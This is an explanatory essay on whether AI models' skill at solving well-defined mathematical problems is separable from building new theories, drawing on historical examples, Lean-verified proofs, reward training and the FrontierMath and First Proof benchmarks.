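# Whether Building Mathematical Theories and Solving Well-Defined Problems Are Separate Abilities in AI, and What Follows for Automating Research

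## Two kinds of mathematical work and what it would mean for them to be separable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now solve mathematical problems that specialists had left open for decades. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. People had already posed these problems before any model worked on them. Many mathematicians think the models are still poor at a different kind of work, inventing the concepts and frameworks from which such problems come. If they are right, and if research depends on that kind of work, then AI systems may keep getting better at set problems without getting closer to doing research by themselves, whether in mathematics or in AI.

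A *well-defined problem* has a statement fixed in advance and an answer that others can recognise as right or wrong. *Theory-building* is the creation of definitions, concepts, conjectures or frameworks that reorganise a subject and make many problems easier. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) draws roughly this distinction. It sorts the year's AI results into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and applications of known techniques to problems where no expert had thought of using them. None of these results needed an extensive new theory. The essay argues that current models are very good at searching and recombining existing ideas but weak at building anything deep and sustained of their own. It also predicts that this gap will close, probably "sooner rather than later".

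The mathematician David Manderscheid made a similar claim after the Riemann proof, in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026). His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer scans than people had thought necessary. He thinks models working with humans might have sped up its invention, but would not have come up with the right questions. This is a judgement about a hypothetical case. Public results support the claim that models solve hard problems, but the claim that they cannot build theory rests mostly on the lack of an example, and a new theory can take years to recognise.

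### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

In his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers distinguished mathematicians whose central aim is to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. He suggested asking mathematicians whether they solve problems to understand mathematics better or understand mathematics to solve problems better. Most would see some truth in both, but many would not give them equal weight. Michael Atiyah told an interviewer in 1984 that he had never started with a particular goal except to understand mathematics. Paul Erdős left a huge number of problems and solutions but much less theory.

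Gowers was describing mathematicians' priorities, and he called it ridiculous to claim that anyone does only one sort of mathematics. Corfield (2007), in a blog post that shares the title of Gowers's essay, *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, also urged care with the labels. Someone who prefers solving problems may still be able to build theories, so the two cultures are poor evidence for two abilities, which limits what they can tell us about AI.

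Much of the essay defends combinatorics against the charge that it is just a collection of isolated results. The field deals largely with finite structures such as graphs (points with lines joining some of them). Gowers replied that combinatorics does have organising ideas, but that they are usually loose general principles instead of precisely stated theorems. One of his examples starts from Ramsey's theorem, in which every pair of N points is joined by a line coloured red or blue. R(k) is the smallest N for which every such colouring contains k points whose connecting lines all share one colour.

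To show that R(k) is large, one needs a colouring with no such set of k points. Erdős did not design one. He coloured the lines at random:

- Any k points have k(k−1)/2 lines between them, so the chance that all of these come out the same colour is 2 × 2^(−k(k−1)/2).
- Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose k points out of N gives the average number of one-coloured sets.
- When N is 2^(k/2), for k of at least 3, that average is below one. So some colouring must have no one-coloured set at all, and R(k) is at least 2^(k/2).

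According to Gowers, the result is famous less for its difficulty or the number of its applications than for the principle that a random example is worth trying when the constraints seem to force the best examples to be evenly spread. Knowing this principle makes other problems easy, such as finding a very large family of subsets of {1, …, n}, any two of which differ in at least n/3 elements. Gowers's main point is that such principles organise combinatorics in the way that deep general theorems organise more theoretical subjects.

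Erdős built a piece of theory while answering a well-defined question. Gowers also asked whether R(k) stays below b^k for some b smaller than 4, a then-open problem that seemed to require building theory first. He thought a clever trick made for that problem alone was very unlikely to settle it. Graph theory had no adequate model for the kind of argument the problem seemed to need, so a solution was almost bound to introduce a major new technique. A well-defined problem can therefore be out of reach for anyone who cannot build theory, which makes it hard to say in advance which ability a difficult problem tests.

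### Abel, Galois and the quintic

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) uses a cleaner contrast from algebra to separate two outcomes of work on a problem. The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree two using arithmetic and a square root. Longer formulas that also use cube roots solve equations of degrees three and four. Mathematicians call such formulas solutions in radicals. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula in radicals exists for equations of degree five.

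That settled a yes-or-no question but left open why some quintics can be solved in radicals and others cannot. The equation x^5 − 2 = 0 has a solution in radicals, the fifth root of 2, while x^5 − x − 1 = 0 has none. As Gangloff remarks, no list of examples could explain the difference.

Évariste Galois explained it with a new kind of object. He attached to each polynomial a group, which is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. In this case, the operations are the rearrangements of the polynomial's roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. He showed that the equation has a solution in radicals exactly when its group can be broken down into stages in which the order of the operations doesn't matter. Roughly, each stage corresponds to extracting a root. The group of x^5 − 2 has 20 members and can be broken down this way. The group of x^5 − x − 1 consists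 of all 120 rearrangements of five roots, and it contains a block of 60 that can't be broken down further and in which order matters.

Before Galois, someone could have asked which quintics have solutions in radicals, but nobody could have said what kind of thing the answer would be. The answer relied on the concept of a group, which appeared nowhere in the statement of the problem and became the basis of a subject with uses far beyond equations. Galois still arrived at the concept by working on a problem, so Gangloff treats the episode as one of several routes by which new concepts arise. The solution and the concept are very different products, but the episode doesn't establish whether different abilities produced them.

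The distinction between building theories and solving problems also differs from the one between proofs and counterexamples. Mathematicians establish an *existential result* by exhibiting a single object, such as a counterexample or a better construction. Abel's theorem is not existential, because it rules out every possible formula, yet it solved a well-defined problem. Gowers wrote in August 2026 that language models can find proofs of difficult statements as well as counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Even if models became excellent at both, the doubt about whether they can build theories would remain.

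### What the training rewards and what Lean certifies

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next, and repeated sampling from those probabilities produces an answer. Developers first train it on vast amounts of existing text, adjusting the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. They do this by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This objective favours likely text, whether or not it is true.

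Reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* adds a training stage that rewards correct answers. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as numbers, code that has to pass tests, or formal proofs. The model generates a batch of attempts at each problem, and the program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and the steps in failed attempts less probable. One common version weights each attempt by how far its score is from the batch average, so a problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail doesn't change the parameters.

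Training that rewards correct answers might produce systems that are better at solving problems than at building theories. A program can check a proof that a given equation has no solution in radicals, but not whether a group is the right object to study. Mathematicians recognised the value of Galois's idea over decades, partly through problems that nobody had posed when he had it. Still, the imbalance doesn't necessarily follow, because an attempt that reaches the right answer by introducing a helpful concept also earns full reward. The reward can therefore favour invention wherever it helps with the problem at hand.

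Much of the recent evidence comes in the form of formal proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions and proofs for a machine to check. A small part of the software, the kernel, verifies that every step follows from a few logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have rewritten the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

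The Riemann proof shows how much such a certificate covers. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks (Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which the proof relies):

- The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The files compile.
- The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly that statement.
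- The proof passes Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers.

Sutherland (2026) states in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim in the file, but, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, it cannot confirm that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis, so human experts have to check that.

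None of the four checks tests whether the proof contains an idea worth keeping. Terence Tao had said in March 2026 that people prize problems like this one partly because a solution would surely require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cites this remark and reports that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that others can apply elsewhere. The proof solves the most famous well-defined problem in mathematics, but it is not yet evidence either way about AI's ability to build theories.

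### Three meanings of "separable"

People who call the two abilities separable may mean that the tasks differ in kind. The quintic supports this claim, but the claim implies little. Translating from French and translating into French are also different tasks, yet one would expect practice at either to help with the other.

Calling the abilities separable may instead mean that a system can score high on one and low on the other. This claim is about a particular system at a particular time, and testing it requires a decent measure of both abilities. Correct answers to set problems are easy to count, but theory-building is hard to measure because, as Gangloff concedes, a concept proves to be genuinely new only once its consequences become clear. A low score on theory-building may also mean only that nobody prompted the system in a way that would draw out a theory.

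Or they may mean that training one ability leaves the other unchanged. The opposite is *transfer*, where training or progress on one kind of task improves performance on another. A gap in measured ability does not rule out transfer. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model solves 40% of a set of hard problems and produces a useful new concept 5% of the time when asked for one. After further training on problems alone, the figures are 80% and 15%. The gap has grown from 35 points to 65, but the training has also tripled the rate of useful concepts. A system might also be strong at both without any transfer, because its developers trained each ability separately.

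Comparing one commercial model with its successor rarely shows whether training on problems transfers to theory building, because developers change the model's size, data and training together. A clean test would vary only the training on problems. Gangloff makes a strong version of the no-transfer claim, that some mathematics is beyond current systems however long they search, and he describes it as a bet he could lose.

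### From mathematics to research

*Research automation* means AI systems doing research work, from coding and running experiments to choosing questions, with little or no human help. The pessimistic argument about it has three steps:

1. The ability to solve well-defined problems and the ability to build theory are separable.
2. Research automation needs theory-building.
3. So gains on well-defined problems will not automate research.

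The argument works only if step 1 is read as a claim about training. Step 3 is about what further gains will bring, and a difference in kind between the tasks is too weak to support it. A gap in today's scores doesn't support it either, because it shows only that today's systems fall short.

Step 3 depends on both step 1 and step 2. If step 1 is false and training on problems does improve theory-building, then progress on problems would supply more of the missing ability, quickly or slowly, even if all research required new concepts. If step 2 is false and research in some field consists of tasks such as making a program run faster or finding which of several designs gives the lowest error, then a system with no talent for theory could automate that field, even if the two abilities are separate.

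Rejecting one of them does not prove that automation is coming, because skill at proofs might not carry over even to well-defined tasks outside mathematics. Understanding AI concludes that nobody knows which of two possibilities is true. Whatever it took to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not generalise far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, or the work may resemble the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, in which case AI progress itself could speed up.

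Step 2 is also a matter of degree. If a field needs a new framework once a decade, people could supply it and leave the rest to machines. That would not be full automation, but it would still greatly change the pace of research. The need for new frameworks may also differ between fields. Mathematicians value a concept like Galois's group partly for the understanding it gives, while an AI laboratory can often count a change as progress if its model performs better, even if no one can explain why.

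## Theoretical arguments for and against a separation

Some researchers think that language models of the current kind cannot invent new concepts, however many problems they train on. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, made this case using an example from physics. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, started from a classification of reasoning by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose own example was a bag of beans:

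- *Deduction* goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans came from it, so these beans are white.
- *Induction* goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans came from the bag and are all white, so the other beans in the bag are probably white too.
- *Abduction* goes from a rule and a surprising result to a case, or a new rule, that would explain the result. The beans in the bag are white and there are white beans on the table, so perhaps they came from the bag.

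Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction, because they learn statistical patterns from text. He cites their formal proofs as evidence that they are quickly mastering deduction, but he thinks they have no mechanism for the kind of abduction that produces new axioms.

Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein could not have deduced his axioms either, since deductions start from axioms. Zahavy argues that Einstein found them by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, which suggested that gravity and acceleration are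 locally the same thing. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks it would need a simulated physical world, where it could intervene and observe what happens, to come up with those assumptions itself.

This is decent evidence about how Einstein worked, but weak evidence that no other route existed. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, cite a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by a largely deductive route from special relativity and quantum theory. They add the case of Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot body gives off infinite energy at high frequencies, and in 1900 Planck removed the infinity by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and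 h is a constant. He didn't need to imagine any bodily sensation to do this.

Balani and Panda conclude that models lack something more basic, physical consequences for being wrong that would force them to give up a rule. Planck's case also fits this conclusion poorly. By October 1900 he had a formula that matched new measurements from Berlin, and he introduced the units of energy two months later to derive it. Induction, in the form of fitting a formula to data, had therefore already narrowed down what the new assumption had to imply.

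### Four sources of new concepts

Zahavy meant his remedy for the physical sciences and wrote only briefly about mathematics, where he thought goals such as generality might replace sense experience. Gangloff took up the mathematical case and concluded that there is no single jump. He describes four ways mathematicians have arrived at new concepts but does not claim that the list is complete.

Mathematicians sometimes turn an existing practice into a mathematical object. In 1936 Alan Turing described the work of a human clerk following a rulebook as an abstract machine. George Boole had earlier done something similar for reasoning with "and", "or" and "not". Gangloff thinks models probably have the data to do this, since their training data covers more about mathematical practice than any person has read. He thinks the obstacle is that nothing in their training makes one practice stand out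 as worth formalising.

Mathematicians have also imported structure from science. In the 1950s they had no general way to tell when two *Bernoulli shifts* were the same. A Bernoulli shift is an endless series of independent rolls of a possibly loaded die. Two of them count as the same if some rule translates each series into the other and back, preserving the probabilities and the passage of time. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics. For a die whose faces have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the faces. Shifts that are the same have equal entropy, so a fair coin, with entropy 1, and a fair three-sided die, with about 1.58, give different shifts. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that any two shifts with equal entropy are the same. A fair four-sided die and a five-sided die with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8 both have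 entropy 2, so a translation between them exists. Gangloff is more hopeful about this route than about the others. A model that could experiment in a simulated world might notice which quantities stay constant and reuse them in pure mathematics.

Mathematicians can also develop new concepts while working on a problem, as they developed groups while working on polynomial equations. Gangloff thinks models do well at such work if the problem asks for an example and badly if it needs a new kind of object.

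The remaining source is a connection between distant fields. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a model that found a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric properties of knots. People could already compute the quantities on both sides, and a mathematician had to construct the theorem that explained the correlation. Gangloff expects models to find links of this sort, but not to develop the mathematics needed to connect two fields that have nothing computable in common.

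Gangloff also distinguishes conjectures by why people pursue them. The Collatz conjecture came from a pattern: halve a number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and every starting number anyone has tried eventually leads to 1. Gerhard Frey's conjecture came from wanting to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Frey supposed that a solution existed with exponent p and used it to build the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Kenneth Ribet showed that this curve would lack a property called modularity. Andrew Wiles, with Richard Taylor, proved that all curves of its kind have that property, so no such solution can exist. Gangloff thinks that models can work backwards from a goal through known lemmas, but that the curves already known would not have led them to Frey's.

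He mainly claims that skill in one of these areas is probably no substitute for skill in another, but his own explanation doesn't support this very well. He traces nearly all the weaknesses to one bottleneck, inventing a new kind of object instead of searching among objects of a known kind. He also leaves open whether hard problems, missing bridges and distant goals call for different abilities or for one ability in different settings. If it is one ability, a system that acquired it in one setting might well have it in the others. The bottleneck therefore matters more to the question of separability than the four-way division does.

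### Can search reach a new kind of object?

Google DeepMind's programs FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeatedly write and improve code to find better mathematical constructions. The problem fixes the type of object they look for, such as a set of points or a method of multiplying matrices. More computing power lets them examine more objects of that type, but not objects of a new type. Gangloff thinks language models work in much the same way, by recombining a learned repertoire of moves. If so, some mathematics would be beyond them however long they searched.

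If current systems do search within a fixed type, the conclusion follows almost by definition. Whether they do is an open question. Gangloff conjectures that they do, because nearly all the headline results from AI systems that choose for themselves what to search for are existential. He also cites a study in which language models did arithmetic using many narrow rules of thumb instead of a general procedure. Both findings fit this conjecture, but the first would also fit models that can invent new kinds of object and seldom do, because developers mostly set them problems that call for examples.

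Lean lets users define new types and structures as well as prove theorems, so a language model writing Lean is not confined to searching within a fixed type. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives the example of a group, which in a language like Lean is a type of elements together with operations for multiplication and inverses and the axioms they obey. This definition takes a few lines of text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so unless its software discards unlikely tokens, the model could in principle write any definition that fits within its output limit.

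In practice the probability may be too small to matter. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a definition of 200 tokens it depends heavily on how likely each token is:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole definition |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 0.9 | about 7 in 10 billion |
| 0.98 | about 1.8% |

The model can express the same things in all three cases. Training changes these probabilities, so it can shift a limit that depends on them, but it would not shift a limit on what the model can express. Gangloff insists that his claim is about what models can reach, not how long they take. For models that write Lean or ordinary code, however, only a claim about time seems to hold.

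The odds of finding a good definition may still be very low. Barkeshli and colleagues illustrate how fast formal mathematics grows by starting with k statements and repeatedly joining every pair with "and". This gives roughly k² statements, then k⁴, then k⁸, so ten statements become about 10³² after five rounds. New definitions shorten some proofs, but each one also adds to the possible moves at every step, so badly chosen definitions make proofs harder to find.

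Gangloff partly answers this by saying that a model may have read a great deal about a practice without ever identifying it as something to formalise. But he admits that every new definition is at some level built from existing pieces, which makes it hard to say where recombination ends. He suggests as a test that a genuinely new concept is usually short and makes it possible to prove results that nobody could prove before.

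*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a narrower version of the jump, using 259 problems and fourteen models. Each problem ruled out the standard way of completing a mathematical structure and left only one correct alternative. Several models found it, so they can depart from the most familiar continuation when the constraints require it. But the problems included those constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which ones a new theory should satisfy.

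### A chessboard with two corners missing

One can also argue that solving problems and making concepts are the same activity on different scales. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) discusses an old puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners are cut off an 8-by-8 board of plain squares. The goal is to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. Every attempt fails, but a failed attempt shows only that one arrangement doesn't work.

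If the squares are coloured alternately, as on a chessboard, each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, and no covering exists. The puzzle mentions only squares and dominoes, so the solver has to introduce the colours, perhaps out of a general habit of looking for something that stays the same in every attempt.

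This problem is well defined and a program can check the proof, so training that rewards correct proofs would also reward inventing the colouring. If hard problems often need inventions like this, training on them is partly training in making concepts.

Asvin G. is more pessimistic about current systems. The essay distinguishes implicit concepts, which change the order in which a solver tries the available moves, from explicit concepts, which add new moves. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, needs only implicit concepts because the rules of Go fix the legal moves. Leonhard Euler needed an explicit one to decide whether a walk through Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. He counted the bridges at each piece of land. A walker who enters a piece of land has to leave it by another bridge, so every piece except the start and the finish needs an even number of bridges.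 All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number (5, 3, 3 and 3), so no such walk was possible. According to Asvin G., a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on a problem, as AlphaGo's do during a game, so it cannot take a step like Euler's.

The comparison with AlphaGo seems wrong. A model's parameters stay fixed while it reasons, but it can write down a definition and use it a page later. In Lean it can also prove lemmas about the definition. The colouring can be defined in one line, by calling the square in row i and column j even if i + j is even and odd otherwise. Adjacent squares differ by one in i + j, and the missing corners have sums of 2 and 16, both even.

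That line also exposes a weakness in the example. The colouring is new to the problem, but it relies on addition and even numbers, which were familiar long before the puzzle, so Gangloff could fairly call it recombination. The solution also probably appears many times in the training data of today's models. Asvin G. concedes that a concept which helps with only one problem is closer to a trick, and says that the best concepts let people ask questions nobody could have asked before.

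The dispute is about whether inventing the concept of a graph or a group is the same kind of step as thinking to colour a board, only bigger. Euler's work on the Königsberg bridges suggests that it can be. Counting the bridges at each place takes no more mathematics than colouring a board, but it led to graph theory. Euler's idea differs from the colouring mostly in what later mathematicians did with it.

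### How a definition could earn a reward

Even if models can write good definitions, training may not encourage them to. Aschieri, in *What is creativity?*, argues that an AI which spent 10,000 steps on a new mathematical language would get no credit, because it would not yet have solved any part of the problem. He points to the history of linear algebra, in which Hermann Grassmann published the ideas of dimension and linear independence in 1844, other mathematicians ignored them for decades, and Giuseppe Peano turned them into the modern definition of a vector space in 1888. Against his own argument, Aschieri notes that students train on set problems for years and have their first deep insights once a PhD gives them more time, so models that run for weeks or months might have such insights too.

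His claim about credit is a little too strong, since a definition that helps an attempt succeed shares in the reward. But a definition often helps with many problems, while the reward covers only one. In a made-up example, half of a model's attempts at a problem try to answer it directly and succeed 30% of the time. The other half set up a general definition first, have less room left for the proof, and succeed 20% of the time. That is below the 25% average, so training makes the definition rarer. Yet the same definition might have raised the success rate on each of 50 later problems from 30% to 40%, and the reward doesn't count the five or so extra problems this would solve.

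A reward for definitions would have to include the gains they bring later. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest valuing an abstraction by how much it compresses proofs. In the simplest version, a definition that takes 40 lines and saves 5 lines in each of 30 proofs is worth 150 − 40 = 110 lines. If it helps with only two proofs, it is worth −30. A program can calculate this value, but rewarding it would favour handy abbreviations. Asvin G. objects that compression leaves out the questions a concept opens up. Zahavy similarly argues that a system aiming for compression might have patched Newton's theory with an extra planet instead of adopting curved space, which made physics more complicated before it made it simpler.

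Developers could instead train a system to estimate which concepts are worth pursuing. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes FERMAT, a reinforcement learning framework in which the task includes making definitions. The paper also presents a method in which a language model writes and improves the rule that scores concepts. The resulting rules worked better than hand-written ones for discovering concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields, both of which mathematicians already know very well.

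Training would be much easier if a score could pick out good definitions as soon as they were written, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied 43,306 definitions in Mathlib, 2,735 of which contributors had listed as main definitions. He measured how often different scores ranked a listed definition above an unlisted one, where guessing would be right half the time. Features available when the definition was written gave the right ranking 61% of the time, and a language model acting as judge did so 55% of the time. A score based on how much later results used the definition was right 68% of the time. For theorems, the figure for features available when the theorem was written was 78%. The main judge was an open model from 2024, so a current model might do better. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system keep new definitions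 provisionally and judge them by their use.

In his August paper Gangloff had already conceded that a program could score a concept by the theorems it yields, but he replied that scoring does not supply the concept to be scored. Turing had to see a clerk's calculations as something to formalise before anyone could compare ways of formalising them. This is right about a program that does not learn from its scores, but in reinforcement learning the score changes what the model proposes next. If a useful definition turns up once in 10,000 attempts, about one in every 160 batches of 64 attempts will include one. Each time, training would make such definitions slightly more likely. Gangloff's reply rules out progress only if the starting rate is zero, or so low that nobody would pay for the search.

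It is harder to decide which later problems should count toward a definition's value. Developers could measure how much a definition raises the success rate on problems held back from training, which would stop a model from building known answers into its definitions. But people would have to write those problems beforehand in the existing vocabulary, and many of the questions that made the concept of a group valuable came up only after mathematicians had it. Barkeshli and colleagues want an autonomous system to propose its own theorems in the new vocabulary and add its discoveries to its knowledge. The system would also have to judge which of its questions were worth answering, and the researchers ask for independent checks on that choice, including human evaluation.

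## Benchmarks of problems whose answers are already known

Benchmarks are the most direct way to measure how well models solve well-defined problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, so different models' scores can be compared. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, uses a program to check final answers, while First Proof, which uses problems from current research, has experts grade whole proofs.

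### FrontierMath's numerical answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, runs the FrontierMath benchmark. Mathematicians write the problems and keep them unpublished, so that the solutions cannot be in models' training data. Each answer is a number or other object that a program can compare with a stored answer, so nobody has to read the working.

Checking a model's answer against a known one is easy and objective, but a model can reach the right answer without a proof. Suppose a problem puts six points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line and asks for the largest possible number of regions inside. With one to five points the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a solver might guess 32. The right answer is 31, so the guess would earn nothing, but it would have earned full marks if the doubling had continued. Problem writers can choose questions whose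 answers are hard to guess, but checking only the answer still can't show whether a model proved it or extrapolated from small cases.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%, about one problem short of perfect. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026), Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

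The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch changed the test in between. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems, and the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong, so the 2025 score may have been too low. That could explain only a little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original 50 problems impossible to get right, two or three correct answers out of the remaining 29 would be only 7% to 10%.

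### First Proof's three rounds

Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, thought that AI companies tended to recast research questions into forms that automated systems could measure. He and ten other mathematicians set up their own test (Harvard Gazette, *When you do the math, humans still rule*, 2026). They took ten lemmas, intermediate results used to prove larger theorems, from their own unpublished work, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They shared the questions and kept the answers encrypted for a short time (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could try the problems between 5 and 13 February 2026, using any system and any amount of human help.

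Nobody graded these attempts formally. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not an organiser, judged that six to eight of the ten problems had been solved across all attempts, including two that public models could solve. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that outside groups solved one more by linking several public models together. The other successes came from AI companies' own systems. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one of them.

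OpenAI at first thought that an unreleased model had probably solved six problems, but withdrew one claim after reading the organisers' commentary. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts. The remaining five successes are therefore partly evidence of how much the staff helped.

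The organisers ran every test themselves in the June 2026 round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors recorded beforehand what was new in each proof and how hard they had found it. They tried the problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and none solved any of the final ten. The organisers dropped two other candidate problems after models linked them to published results that settled them quickly. The final set was therefore probably harder for models than a random sample of similar problems.

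Four systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, another from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, and two or three specialist referees graded each of the 39 submissions as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The top two grades counted as a pass. A gap in a proof was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the fix.

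First Proof repeated the exercise in October 2026 with five systems and problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer counted as worse than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores, where 0.5 or more counts as correct.

| System | Correct in June | Correct in October |
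|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| UCLA's harness | 5 | – |
| Momus | 1 | – |
| MerLean, a harness using OpenAI models | – | 4 |
| Siege, Anthropic's system using Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3 |
| Humanize, using the downloadable model Kimi K3 | – | 0 |
| At least one system | 7 | 10 |

Siege got three right out of the five problems it attempted and declined to answer five others. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June. This implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil, but it had passed six. Errors from OpenAI's servers had prevented it from answering another problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main base model, solved alone. The cost also fell, from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model.

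These figures suggest rapid progress, but ten problems are a small sample and each round used different ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the June and October results into one success rate, because the scoring rules also changed. Even so, the October round allowed problems with longer human proofs, and every problem was solved by at least one system.

### What a correct proof leaves out

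Every First Proof problem comes with its statement already written. Abouzaid and his co-organisers say that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, another research-level benchmark that *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists, has the same limit. Its 100 questions, from 49 mathematicians, all have unique, well-defined answers.

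Litt thinks that finding the statement of a lemma is often harder than proving it. A June problem by Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy supports this. It concerned lattices (regular grids of points) built from trees (networks without loops). In the summer of 2020 they worked on a conjecture in this area and proved only a special case. In 2023 they tried again and realised that they could prove a stronger result. The AI systems received that stronger statement and an instruction to prove it, which implied that it was true. Two systems produced essentially flawless proofs without having to find the statement themselves.

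Another June problem concerned a new geometric object defined by Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues, built from all the ways of joining the letters of a word in pairs with curves that may cross. The question was whether the object could be shrunk continuously to a point. Sarkar wrote that the novelty lay in the definition, and that anyone who understood it could work out the object's properties fairly easily. He and his colleagues spent two or three hours trying to prove one such property before they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems also found counterexamples, which showed that they could understand and use an unfamiliar concept. That is a real part of research, but the problem didn't test whether they could have thought of the concept themselves.

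Litt also noticed that human solutions in the February round often introduced new objects and terms, while the models' solutions did not. Similarly, a June referee complained that ChatGPT's proof of the Greene and McCoy result followed the same general strategy as the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The proof still received the top grade. The organisers had told referees that a comprehensible, correct proof should get at least minor revisions, however bad its explanations or citations. That rule is sensible for measuring correctness, but it means a proof can pass equally well whether or not it introduces a useful concept.

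One June problem did ask for something like a new object. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer wanted a combinatorial interpretation of certain whole numbers, meaning a collection of things that the numbers count. For example, the coefficient of xᵏ in (1 + x)ⁿ counts the ways of choosing k things from n. Three systems passed, with interpretations that differed from each other and from the human one. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was simpler than the human interpretation but more contrived and less natural. UCLA's combined two ingredients with no genuine relation, and ChatGPT's contained an extra number that made it slightly unnatural.

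So the models can construct new objects when a problem requires them. The referees had reservations about which objects the models chose. Naturalness is partly a matter of taste, but it often affects whether other people can use an idea. It was not required for a passing grade.

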